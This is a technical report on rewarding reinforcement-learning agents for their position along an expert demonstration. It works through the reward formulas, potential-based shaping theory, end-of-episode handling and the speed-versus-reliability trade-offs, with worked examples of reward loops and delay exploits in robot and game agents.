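# Rewarding an agent for its position along an expert demonstration: exploits, speed and reliability

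## How position in a demonstration becomes a reward

A position reward is based on how far a learning agent has progressed along an expert's recorded demonstration of a task. The expert may be a person steering a robot arm, a player in a gameplay video, or a program that can already do the task. The recording is a sequence of states, with or without the actions between them. The agent gets reward for reaching states like those that come later in the recording, and doesn't have to copy every move. Most work on such rewards is in robotics, where agents complete the task too rarely to learn much from the obvious reward (1 on completion, 0 otherwise).

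### Basic terms, and the trouble with paying only for completion

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a *state* s, such as a robot's joint angles and the pose of an object, or a camera image. It takes an *action*, reaches a new state s′ and receives a number called the *reward*. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting state until the agent finishes, fails or runs out of time.

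The *return* is the sum of an episode's rewards, each multiplied by γ^t, where t is the number of steps until the reward and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. A higher γ gives later rewards more weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for about 0.37 if it is a hundred steps ahead and about 0.00004 if it is a thousand steps ahead. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

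The *task reward* is the reward for what the designer wants. It is usually sparse, meaning that nearly every step gives the same reward. *WayEx* (Levy, Saini and Shrivastava, 2024), a method for learning robot tasks from one demonstration, uses the common version that gives 0 in the goal state and −1 everywhere else. An agent that starts with random actions may never reach the goal. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the first points are about 100 steps from the start, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the distance (Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues, 2018, *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*). Even if the agent succeeds by luck, discounting leaves only a faint signal at the early steps that made the success possible.

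*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), starts with a second problem. A success signal at the end of a task doesn't show whether a given action moved the task forward, did nothing or undid earlier work. A robot that folds nine-tenths of a shirt and drops it gets the same 0 as a robot that never moved.

### Computing position

Position, written φ(s), is either a number from 0 at the start of the demonstration to 1 at its end, or a count of demonstration steps. Frame i of N in the demonstration has position i/N. Assigning positions to the states the agent visits is harder, because they almost never match recorded states exactly.

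One way to find the agent's position in a demonstration is to match its state to the nearest demonstration state and use that state's place in the sequence. Levy and colleagues describe each state by parameters such as object pose and gripper velocity, and measure nearness by straight-line distance. They accept a match only if every parameter lies within a threshold, which they widen by 0.001 whenever the agent fails to match ten times in a row.

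Matching also works on video. *RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's last five frames with every five-frame clip of a single demonstration, using a network trained on ordinary videos with no robot data. The agent is assigned the position of the best-scoring clip if the score exceeds a confidence threshold; otherwise it keeps its previous position. The matching doesn't depend on elapsed time, so the agent can pause or go faster than the expert did.

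A coarser method rewards the agent for reaching checkpoints. Aytar and colleagues placed one every 16 frames along a YouTube video of someone playing an Atari game. The video's colours and resolution differed from what the agent saw, so the researchers first trained a network to map both kinds of image into a common space. The agent earned 0.5 whenever its view came close enough to a checkpoint. Only the next two checkpoints counted, so the agent could miss one but could not skip to the end of the video. With this reward, the agent beat human-level scores on three very hard Atari games, even when the games' own points were withheld.

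Most recent systems instead train a *progress estimator*, a model that predicts position from images or other observations. The training labels are based on time. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a frame's label is the time since the start divided by the time to completion, which the paper calls a "numerical proxy" for progress. *Progress Predicts Policy* (2026) divides the frame's index by the length of the episode and subtracts 1, so the labels rise from −1 to 0.

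Other designs vary the label:

- Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, train on pairs of frames. For frames u and v of a T-frame video the label is (v − u)/(T − 1), which is negative when the second frame comes earlier. Successful videos thereby supply examples of going backwards as well.
- Yang, Tjia and colleagues (2024), in *Rank2Reward*, use only the order of frames. Their model learns which of two frames comes later and turns the result into a score between 0 and 1.
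- Lee, Szot and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizable Imitation Learning from Observation via Inferring Goal Proximity*, estimate nearness to the goal in time, and keep updating the estimator on the agent's own experience so that it does not overrate unfamiliar states.

The update in the last of these has the drawback of pushing the score of every state the agent visits towards zero, including states on a shorter route than the expert took (*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, 2025).

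All these methods assume that later steps in a demonstration are closer to completing the task. *Rank2Reward* states explicitly that it assumes the demonstrations are optimal and that optimal behaviour makes steady progress towards the goal. Liu and colleagues give a decent argument for using time to measure progress. If every step before the goal carries a penalty of 1 and the expert minimises the total penalty, then the number of steps left in the recording exactly equals the remaining penalty, which makes time an ideal measure of progress.

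An expert's progress comes in jumps and plateaus, which time labels smooth away. If a demonstrator spends a fifth of the recording lining up a peg with a hole, the label rises by 0.2 while almost nothing in the scene changes. Zhang and colleagues list this among the field's limitations.

The same image can appear at two positions in a demonstration. Liu and colleagues describe a hand that reaches towards a drawer four steps before the goal, then withdraws through the same spot one step before the goal. A model that sees only single images can't distinguish the two moments, so it learns to predict the average, 2.5 steps from the goal. They address this by giving the model a short history of frames.

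### Being close to the demonstration and being far along it

Position along a demonstration is easy to confuse with similarity to it. The survey *Boosting Reinforcement Learning and Planning with Demonstrations* (2023) describes distance from the demonstrated trajectory as the typical basis for a hand-built reward of this kind, but that distance doesn't measure how far along the trajectory the agent is.

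The clearest example of a pure similarity reward comes from Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*. They compare the agent's state and action with every demonstrated state-action pair. If the actions differ, the similarity is 0. If they agree, it is

g(s, s_d) = exp(−½ (s − s_d)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − s_d)),

where s_d is the demonstrated state and Σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. The value is 1 for an exact match. The score Φ of a state-action pair is the highest similarity to any demonstrated pair, and the agent receives γ times its new score minus its old one, on top of the task reward.

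Φ is equally high at every point along a demonstration, and low and flat elsewhere. An agent that takes the expert's action in the expert's first state scores 1, and so does an agent at the expert's last state, even though the first agent has made no progress along the demonstration and the second has finished it.

In Cart Pole, one of their two test tasks, it is plainly better to measure similarity than position. The agent keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart for as long as it can, so there is no finish to approach, and step 100 of a demonstration is no better than step 10. A single 128-step demonstration with 5% random moves let the agent learn much faster than it did from the task reward alone. In a version of Super Mario, a demonstration by a mediocre player also sped up learning. A companion study, *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (Suay, Brys and colleagues, 2015), found that this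 kind of similarity score captures local information well, but that a reward inferred from the demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning (working out what goal would explain the expert's behaviour) held up better when the demonstrations were bad.

Practical position rewards still need closeness, because matching the agent to a demonstration state far from its own means little. *WayEx* counts a match only when the two states are close, then sets the reward by the match's position in the demonstration. The reward is minus the discounted count of steps left, so at γ = 0.9 a match ten steps from the end gives about −6.9 and a match to the final state gives −1. *Learning Sparse Control Tasks from Pixels by Latent Nearest-Neighbor-Guided Explorations* (2023) similarly gives a full bonus near the end of a demonstration and a heavily reduced one near its beginning. *Neural Network Dynamics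 for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Model-Free Fine-Tuning* (2017) uses a trajectory-following reward with separate terms that penalize sideways distance from the path and reward forward movement along it.

There is some direct evidence that the distinction matters. The RARM experiments included a variant whose reward at every step was the agent's raw similarity to the best-matching clip, and it did worse than the full method across nine simulated manipulation tasks. However, the variant removes both the conversion of a match into a position and the rule that rewards only new progress, so the difference can't be attributed to position alone.

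### The reward formulas on one run

Once each state has a position, the designer has to decide how to turn positions into rewards. For example, an agent might start at position 0 of a ten-step demonstration and move to positions 2, 5, 4 and 10 over four steps. The totals below add up its rewards without the discounting used in a return.

| Reward | Payment for moving from s to s′ | Payments on this run | Total |
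|---|---|---|---|
| Full | φ(s′) | 2, 5, 4, 10 | 21 |
| Difference | φ(s′) − φ(s) | 2, 3, −1, 6 | 10 |
| Discounted difference, γ = 0.9 | γφ(s′) − φ(s) | 1.8, 2.5, −1.4, 5 | 7.9 |
| Best-so-far | any advance beyond the furthest position yet | 2, 3, 0, 5 | 10 |
| Gains only | any advance on the previous position | 2, 3, 0, 6 | 11 |

The *full reward* at each step equals the agent's current position, so the total depends on how long the agent spends at each position. Waiting one extra step at position 5 would raise the total from 21 to 26. *Rank2Reward* uses this type of reward, with each step's reward based on the current state's progress score, weighted by how much that state resembles the expert's.

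The *difference reward* is the change in the agent's position at each step, so it is negative when the agent loses ground. The rewards add up to the final position minus the first, whatever happened in between, and waiting adds nothing. Lee and colleagues use the change in estimated nearness to the goal, with a penalty where the estimator is unsure. *TimeRewarder* uses the signed distance that its model predicts between one frame and the next, and adds a bonus for success.

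The *discounted difference* multiplies the new position by γ before subtracting the old one. If these rewards are discounted as in a return, they sum to 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.561, because the positions in the middle cancel again. Adding the discounted difference to the task reward is called *potential-based reward shaping*, and φ is called the *potential*. The method is appealing because Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that it leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Brys and colleagues use similarity instead of position as the potential, and rely on the same theorem to ensure that poor demonstrations cannot change which policy is best.

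The *best-so-far reward* rewards the agent only for progress beyond the furthest position it has already reached in the episode. On this run it matches the difference reward, because the agent finishes at its furthest point. Had the run stopped at 4, the difference reward would have totalled 4 and the best-so-far reward 5. Computing it requires remembering the furthest position, since two agents in the same state can receive different rewards for the same move. RARM uses a version that gives 1 for any confident new best, however large the advance, and would total 3 on this run. The Atari checkpoints work similarly.

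Rewarding gains in position without penalizing losses looks almost identical, but it gives one more point on this run because the agent is rewarded twice for the step from 4 to 5. Nothing in the formula prevents the agent from slipping back and repeating the step for more reward.

The same calculation can be used without a demonstration. In *Learning to Present* (2026), a language-model agent that builds slide decks receives the change in a quality score as its reward after each action, which the paper describes as potential-based shaping. The usual term for such rewards, with or without a demonstration, is *progress reward*.

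### Where such rewards are used now

Rewarding only success is still the norm in robot learning, according to Zhang and colleagues, but methods for scoring progress have multiplied quickly. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 114 methods for judging robot behaviour with large pretrained models. It sorts them into five families by what they assess, and one family estimates how far along the robot is in its task. Some of these methods use time labels, while others prompt a vision-language model (which takes in both images and text) for an estimate.

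The most important use of RARM for this report is training a policy. Yang, Wang and colleagues used it as the reward for improving a pretrained policy on a real two-armed robot. After 30 practice attempts per task, the robot picked up an eraser in 17 of 30 tests, compared with 9 of 30 when only success earned reward. It passed an object from one hand to the other in 14 of 30, compared with 5 of 30. These are small samples from one robot, but they show why rewarding every advance is useful. Attempts on a real robot are slow, and this reward helps the policy learn more from each one.

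The same scores have other uses. Zhang and colleagues list monitoring a robot while it works, ranking several attempts, filtering training data, planning, and recovering from failures. Liang and colleagues mention a system that uses a progress and success model to decide when to ask a human for help.

These jobs differ in how much error is acceptable. Picking the best of ten finished attempts only requires scores that rank them correctly. A reward used in training has to remain reliable while a policy searches, over many thousands of steps, for whatever the formula rewards.

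## Theory: what each formula pays for

Training pushes a policy towards the highest return it can find, so adding up a formula's rewards over a whole episode shows which behaviour it encourages. An episode of T steps runs through positions φ_0, φ_1, …, φ_T, where φ_t is the agent's position after t steps. The reward for the step from φ_t to φ_{t+1} has weight γ^t.

### Totals without discounting

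Without discounting (γ = 1), the full reward adds up to φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_T, which is the area under the curve of the agent's position against time. The agent can enlarge that area by advancing sooner, getting further along the demonstration or making the episode last longer. If every episode has the same length, only the first two are possible, and the best policy advances quickly and stays near the end of the demonstration, which is roughly what a designer would want.

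The difference reward adds up to

(φ_1 − φ_0) + (φ_2 − φ_1) + … + (φ_T − φ_{T−1}) = φ_T − φ_0.

Such a sum *telescopes*, because every position in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. An agent therefore earns 1 whether it finishes in 20 steps or 2,000.

For the best-so-far reward, let m_t be the furthest position the agent has reached by step t. The reward at each step is the change in m, so the rewards also telescope, summing to m_T − φ_0.

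Rewarding gains without penalizing losses lets an agent increase its total reward by losing ground and regaining it. Its gains minus its losses must equal φ_T − φ_0, so its gains alone add up to φ_T − φ_0 + L, where L is all the ground it lost along the way.

### What discounting changes

With γ below 1, the difference reward no longer telescopes cleanly. Take any position φ_t in the middle of the episode. The agent receives γ^{t−1}φ_t on arriving there and gives up γ^tφ_t on leaving, one step later. The charge comes later, so it is slightly smaller, and γ^{t−1}(1 − γ)φ_t is left over. The starting position appears only as a charge and the final position only as a payment. Collecting the terms gives

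Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} γ^t(φ_{t+1} − φ_t) = γ^{T−1}φ_T − φ_0 + (1 − γ) Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} γ^{t−1}φ_t.

The sum on the right is the return of the full reward over every step but the last. In an episode that never ends, γ^{T−1}φ_T shrinks to nothing and the sum covers everything, which leaves

difference return = (1 − γ) × full-reward return − φ_0.

The factor 1 − γ is a positive constant and the agent can't influence its starting position, so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Waiting at 0.9 gives the agent 0.9 per step under the full reward and nothing under the difference reward, which instead rewards the agent once, on arrival. At γ = 0.99, a single reward of 0.9 is worth as much as 0.009 at every step from then on, which is the full reward multiplied by 1 − γ. If the episode has no end, switching from positions to changes in position therefore doesn't change which policy is best, even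 if the designer hoped it would stop the agent from lingering at intermediate steps, a failure that *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls a "semantic trap".

The discounted difference removes the mismatch. Arriving at φ_t now adds γ × γ^{t−1}φ_t = γ^tφ_t to the return, and leaving it later subtracts the same amount. All the middle terms cancel, and the return is γ^Tφ_T − φ_0.

On the earlier run through positions 0, 2, 5, 4 and 10, with γ = 0.9, the weighted payments are 1.8 + 2.25 − 1.134 + 3.645 = 6.561, which is the 0.9⁴ × 10 that the formula gives. The other formulas give different returns on the same run:

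| Reward | Discounted return | On this run, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Σ_{t=1}^{T} γ^{t−1}φ_t | 17.03 |
| Difference | γ^{T−1}φ_T − φ_0 + (1 − γ)Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} γ^{t−1}φ_t | 7.29 + 0.974 = 8.264 |
| Discounted difference | γ^Tφ_T − φ_0 | 6.561 |
| Best-so-far | the difference formula, with m_t in place of φ_t | 8.345 |
| Gains only | the difference return plus the discounted losses | 8.264 + 0.81 = 9.074 |

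A one-line identity ties the first three together:

γφ(s′) − φ(s) = [φ(s′) − φ(s)] − (1 − γ)φ(s′).

The discounted difference is the plain difference minus a small penalty, equal to 1 − γ times the agent's new position. At γ = 0.99, an agent standing still at 0.9 loses 0.009 per step. The penalty can make the reward negative even when the agent advances. If the demonstration has 1,000 steps, each step advances the expert by 0.001, and an agent that copies the expert's step from 0.900 to 0.901 receives 0.99 × 0.901 − 0.9, or about −0.008. Someone inspecting individual rewards could mistake this for a bug. Over the whole episode, the penalty cancels the leftover terms that the plain difference would have added to the return.

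### The shaping theorem

The cancellation is the reason why potential-based reward shaping is safe. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, considered a task with reward R and a second version of the same task with reward R + F, where

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

and the potential Φ can be any function of the state. They proved that every policy that is optimal in the second version is optimal in the first, and the other way round.

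The proof is short. Let Q\*(s, a) be the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits a return into the next reward and everything after it:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R + γ max_{a′} Q\*(s′, a′)].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the expectation:

Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max_{a′} (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

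This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q\* − Φ as its solution. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. Klassen (2016) adds, in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the same identity holds for any policy, not just optimal ones. This matters because training rarely finds an exact optimum. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best on the shaped reward also falls 0.05 short on the task reward.

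Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same result by counting visits. The expected discounted number of times an agent leaves a state equals the probability of starting there plus γ times the expected discounted number of arrivals. Shaping subtracts Φ(s) for each departure and adds γΦ(s) for each arrival, so the total for each state is −Φ(s) times the probability of starting there, which no policy can change. The plain difference adds Φ(s) for each arrival instead, so the total also depends on how often the agent arrives, and therefore on its policy. Grześ points out that a form like Φ(s′) − Φ(s) would keep the best policy in a discounted task only if the designer fitted it to that task's transition probabilities, which are seldom known.

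The guarantee has conditions, and position rewards can break several of them:

- The shaping term must use the same γ as the learning algorithm. A designer who trains at γ = 0.99 and computes plain differences has in effect used γ = 1 in the shaping term.
- The potential must depend on the state alone. To bring the best-so-far reward under the theorem, the designer would have to include the furthest position m in the state and pay γm′ − m.
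- If γ = 1, every policy must eventually reach a final state that gives no further reward, and the potential there must be 0.
- There must be a task reward to preserve. In an endless episode the discounted difference on its own gives every policy the same return, −φ_0, and the agent has no reason to prefer finishing to standing still.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial estimates of Q were higher by Φ. Shaping therefore acts as a first guess at how much each state is worth. A good guess speeds up learning, while a bad one slows it until experience corrects the guess. The ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy, because the agent then has nothing left to learn about how states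 compare. By Liu and colleagues' argument for time labels, position counted in demonstration steps matches that value up to a constant if there is no discounting, each step gives a reward of −1, and the expert took the shortest route. A slow expert gives a worse guess but doesn't change the best policy.

### When the episode ends

Most robot tasks do end, and the leftover term γ^Tφ_T then matters. For an episode that stops in state s_N after N steps, Grześ derives

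shaped return = task return + γ^NΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

The agent can't influence Φ(s_0), but its actions determine where the episode ends. In his example, the agent chooses between two final states from a state with potential 0. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the agent receives 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so it picks the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, and any normal discount factor is far above that.

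His solution is to set the potential to 0 in whichever state the episode stops. On the run above, the last shaping reward becomes 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 instead of 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5. The shaping rewards then sum to 0, so the task reward alone determines how good the run was. The final negative reward applies even when the agent succeeds, but it only cancels the shaping rewards the agent received earlier. An agent that reaches 0.9 and then breaks the part also loses its earlier shaping rewards, and it gets no task reward.

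If the designer keeps the potential of the final state, failed attempts earn credit for partial progress. With no discounting and a task reward of 1 for success, a policy that always fails at position 0.9 earns 0.9. A policy that succeeds four times in ten, and otherwise fails at position 0, earns only 0.4 × (1 + 1) = 0.8. Setting the final potential to 0 changes the scores to 0 and 0.4, which restores the task reward's ranking. Credit for partial progress also changes how much risk an agent will accept for a shortcut.

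Another option is to leave the potentials unchanged and give no shaping reward on the last step. Grześ had suggested this in earlier work and found that it fails. The discounted shaping rewards then sum to γ^{N−1}Φ(s_{N−1}) − Φ(s_0), so the agent still receives credit for its position one step before the end. A robot that was at 0.89 one step before a drop at 0.9 therefore loses almost no credit.

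Grześ shows that in an undiscounted task the potential at final states can be any constant, not just 0, as long as all final states share it. The agent then collects the same amount however it finishes. With discounting, a shared positive constant C contributes γ^N C, which is larger for shorter episodes and so favours ending early, whether the agent succeeds or fails.

Time limits count as endings too. If an attempt stops after 200 steps, the state at step 200 has potential 0 for that attempt but keeps its usual potential in attempts that continue past it. The identity in the proof implies one exception, for learning algorithms that treat a time limit as an interruption and add their own estimate of the reward the agent would still have earned. In the shaped task that estimate is already lower by Φ(s_N), so the designer should keep the potential there, because setting it to 0 would subtract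 Φ(s_N) twice.

Current systems differ in how they treat final states. *Event2Reward* adds γp_{t+1} − p_t to the task reward, where p is the predicted progress, and sets the potential to 0 in final states. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, have a language model write a progress function as code, and reward the agent with the function's discounted difference plus a bonus b for success. They state the invariance theorem without a condition on final states. This is harmless if episodes can end only in success and success always has position 1. The return is then γ^{T−1}(b + γ) − φ_0, so policies rank the same as they would under the bonus alone. The theorem as stated no longer holds if an episode can also end in failure or at a time limit that the algorithm treats as final.

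### Potentials that change during training

The proof above assumes a fixed potential, but many progress estimators keep learning while the agent trains. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extend the theorem to potentials that change over time. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. The middle terms still cancel, because the agent receives and returns the same number for each state. The return differs from the task return only by Φ(s_0, t_0), the potential of the first state when the agent was there.

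The timing is easy to get wrong in code. Suppose the estimator scores a state 0.4 when the agent arrives, and an update raises the score to 0.5 before the agent leaves. If the program looks up the score again on departure, it adds 0.4 and then subtracts 0.5. The agent loses 0.1 for passing through that state, and the loss depends on its route. Storing the arrival score and subtracting it at the next step avoids the problem.

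Devlin and Kudenko show that the agent's policy can settle even if the potential never does, contrary to what some earlier researchers had held. Their demonstrations used random potentials that never stabilise. A learned progress score that drifts throughout training therefore can't change which policy is best, provided that the agent receives the discounted difference in the score alongside a task reward. This guarantee doesn't cover systems such as that of Lee and colleagues, who reward the agent for the plain change in an estimate that they keep updating. Devlin and Kudenko's proof also assumes an endless episode, so the rule about final states still applies, and Grześ confirms that his analysis covers changing potentials.

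Wiewiora's equivalence between potential-based shaping and initial value estimates no longer holds when the potential changes during training, because the initial estimates can't account for later updates to the potential. A changing potential continues to influence the agent's exploration throughout training, which can help or hurt learning.

### Loops that pay

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known failure of a reward for progress. The agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost nothing while heading away.

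Klassen illustrates the effect of the plus sign in front of L with a row of states leading to a goal. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal. One step forward and one step back then give (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, and without discounting the agent can repeat this until its total exceeds any goal reward. If the designer instead gives the states potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, each step back also subtracts 3, so the round trip totals −2, as it did before shaping.

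Discounting limits the reward an agent can collect by moving back and forth, but doesn't remove it. Suppose an agent alternates between positions 0.5 and 0.6, and the reward counts only gains. It receives 0.1 on every second step. At γ = 0.99, doing this forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 5. Following the rest of the demonstration would add only 0.5 in gains, plus perhaps 1 for completing the task.

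According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the undiscounted requirement is that the shaping rewards along any path that returns to its starting state sum to 0. The difference reward meets this requirement at γ = 1. When γ is below 1, a round trip that gains g and then loses it earns a small net reward of (1 − γ)g, because the loss comes one step later and is discounted more. Circling still isn't the best choice, because repeating the round trip forever earns only about half of what the agent would earn by climbing once and staying there.

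The cycle rule also exposes a weakness in some learned rewards. If the frame-pair model of Liu and colleagues predicts +0.10 for a movement and −0.08 for its reverse, the agent gains 0.02 every time it goes back and forth. A system that assigns each state one position and rewards the difference between positions can't have this flaw, however wrong the positions are. That is a fairly strong reason to prefer it when a policy will train against the reward for a long time.

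### Refusing to finish

The full reward has its own exploit, which lets the agent collect reward without moving. Suppose the agent is at position 0.9 and completing the task ends the episode. Completion gives a reward of 1, once. Waiting for 50 steps gives 50 × 0.9 = 45, and the agent can still complete the task afterwards. With discounting, waiting forever is worth 0.9/(1 − γ), which is 90 at γ = 0.99. A designer could add a completion bonus, but it would have to exceed 89, far more than the usual task reward of 1, before finishing became the better choice.

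The problem arises when rewards are always positive and completing the task stops them. If the episode instead continues after completion and the agent keeps receiving 1 per step, finishing is worth 100, which is more than waiting. A per-step score like that of *Rank2Reward* is therefore reasonable in fixed-length episodes but risky when success ends the episode early.

Continuing to pay for the final position also explains why the difference reward doesn't have this problem. Rearranging the earlier formula gives

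difference return = (1 − γ) × [full-reward return + γ^Tφ_T/(1 − γ)] − φ_0.

The second term in the brackets is the value of receiving φ_T at every step forever after the episode ends. An agent rewarded for differences therefore behaves like an agent with full reward that keeps receiving reward for its final position. At 0.9, it gains 0.1 by finishing and nothing by waiting, and the 0.1 is worth less the longer it waits. The same term applies when the episode ends in failure, so the agent behaves as if it also keeps receiving reward for the position at which it failed.

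The same bias appeared earlier in the neighbouring field of *adversarial imitation learning*, where a classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. The agent is rewarded for actions that the discriminator classifies as the expert's. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) noticed that a common version of this reward is never negative. It is −log(1 − D), where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the action came from the expert. Since the agent implicitly receives zero reward after an episode ends, it benefits from every extra step, which they call a survival bonus.

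They illustrate the bonus with three states, 1, 2 and a goal. The expert goes from 1 to 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and then to the goal. The step back never occurs in the demonstration, so it earns about 0. For the expert's route to have the higher return, the reward for moving from 1 to 2 must be less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the reward for reaching the goal, or about 2% of it at γ = 0.99. With a fully trained discriminator, D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, because that move makes up half of each agent's actions. D = 2/3 for the final move, which makes up half of the expert's actions and a quarter of the other agent's. The first reward is then about 63% of the second, far above the 2% limit, so the detour has the higher return.

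In their experiments, the bonus helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Kostrikov and colleagues trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to stay upright, with the discriminator fixed at 0.5 for everything, so the reward held no information about the expert. The robot still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly, because the constant reward for staying alive happened to suit the task. A simulated robot arm that had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible needed the opposite incentive. With the positive reward, it failed completely to reproduce the expert's behaviour, despite 600 human demonstrations.

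Making every reward negative gives the agent a reason to end the episode early instead of prolonging it. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the tendency to prolong episodes survival bias and the tendency to end them termination bias, and traces both to the implicit 0 at the end of an episode. If a designer used labels from −1 to 0, like those of *Progress Predicts Policy*, as the full reward at each step, an agent waiting at the equivalent of 0.9 would receive −0.1 per step until it completed the task, so it would have no reason to wait. But an agent stuck near the start would receive almost −1 per step, and could stop the penalty by failing immediately. Subtracting a constant from the position can therefore remove the reason to delay finishing but may add a reason to fail early, while the difference reward stays the same.

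Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by learning a reward for the end of an episode instead of treating it as worth 0. They add a marker to the state that shows when an episode has ended, and the discriminator learns the reward for that state from the expert's own endings. With this change, the robot arm learned quickly from the same kind of human demonstrations. According to the 2020 paper, the method doesn't handle tasks with several kinds of ending, only some of which count as completion. An arm can finish an attempt by inserting a plug, dropping it or hitting a safety limit, and one learned value can't be right for all of these. Position rewards also need a separate number for each kind of ending. If the designer chooses none, the plain difference uses whatever position the agent held when the attempt stopped.

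## Theory: speed, reliability and risk through an episode

An agent often has to choose between a slow route that works and a fast one that might fail. Suppose the fast route succeeds with probability p. The *acceptance threshold* is the value of p at which both routes have the same expected return. A reward-maximising agent takes the fast route if p is above the threshold, and otherwise takes the slow one.

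Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use the same number to check reward functions for self-driving cars, and call it an indifference point. Let B be the return from playing safe, C the return from a gamble that succeeds and A the return from a gamble that fails. The options are equal when B = pC + (1 − p)A, so

p = (B − A)/(C − A).

Compared with playing safe, the agent loses B − A if it fails and gains C − B if it succeeds. The threshold for the chance of success is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain. For example, an agent that could lose 9 or gain 1 needs a chance of success above 0.9 to justify the risk.

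This example is hypothetical, and its thresholds were calculated for this report, not taken from published experiments. The demonstration has ten steps, so positions run from 0 to 10. A safe walk gains one position per step. The agent also gets one chance to take a shortcut, which either moves it straight to position 10 or ends the episode. Under the full reward, a failed shortcut earns nothing. An agent that reaches position 10 early stays there until time runs out.

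### Speed against reliability

Suppose the agent is at the start with 20 steps left and no discounting. Under the full reward, the walk earns 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 on the way and then 10 on each of the remaining ten steps, for a total of 155. A successful jump earns 10 on all 20 steps, so jumping is worth 200p. The agent jumps if p is above 155/200 = 0.775, which means it accepts a failure rate of up to 22.5% to finish nine steps sooner.

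Under the difference reward, the walk earns 10 and the jump earns 10p. The agent never jumps if p is below 1, because it gains nothing by arriving early.

The threshold under the full reward also depends on the time limit. With N steps (N at least 10), the walk earns 10N − 45 and the jump earns 10Np on average, so the threshold is 1 − 4.5/N. That is 0.55 for 10 steps, 0.775 for 20 and 0.955 for 100. A successful jump always earns 45 more than walking, but a failed jump loses more reward when the episode is longer. Shortening episodes to speed up training therefore also leads the agent to take riskier jumps.

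With enough time, an agent can earn more under the full reward by advancing quickly and stopping partway than by completing the task slowly. An agent that advances half a position per step and completes the task on step 20 earns 105. An agent that advances one position per step to position 8 and stays there for the remaining 12 steps earns 36 + 12 × 8 = 132. *ViStep-RL* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that work from images over many steps. Under the full reward, an agent that holds partial evidence and never answers earns more than one that progresses steadily to completion, and the gap grows linearly with the number of steps.

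Some designs remove the incentive for speed. A best-so-far reward of 1 for any new best, like the one in RARM, gives the walk 10 and a successful jump only 1, so the agent avoids even a shortcut that is certain to work. *APEX* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to climb onto high platforms, penalises every step that doesn't beat the robot's best position so far. The paper notes that this reward "does not encourage rushing". The drawback is that any improvement avoids the penalty, however small, so the robot can inch forward without being penalised.

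### One step behind schedule

Now suppose the agent has one step too few to finish by walking, so walking will only get it to position 9. It might be at position 0 with 9 steps left, or at position 8 with 1 step left. In both cases the jump is its only way to complete the task.

Under the full reward, an agent at position 0 earns 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 by walking and 90p by jumping, so the threshold is 0.5. At position 8 it earns 9 by walking and 10p by jumping, so the threshold is 0.9. The agent therefore accepts riskier jumps early in the episode than late. At the start it earns little per step, and a successful jump would double its total. Near the end a successful jump adds only 1, while a failed one loses the 9 it would have earned by walking.

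The difference reward has the opposite effect if a failed agent keeps the position it has earned. At position 0, walking gains 9 and jumping gains 10p, so the threshold is 0.9. At position 8, walking gains 1 and jumping gains 2p, so the threshold is 0.5. By then the agent keeps 8 points even if it fails, so a failed jump loses only the 1 point it would have gained by walking.

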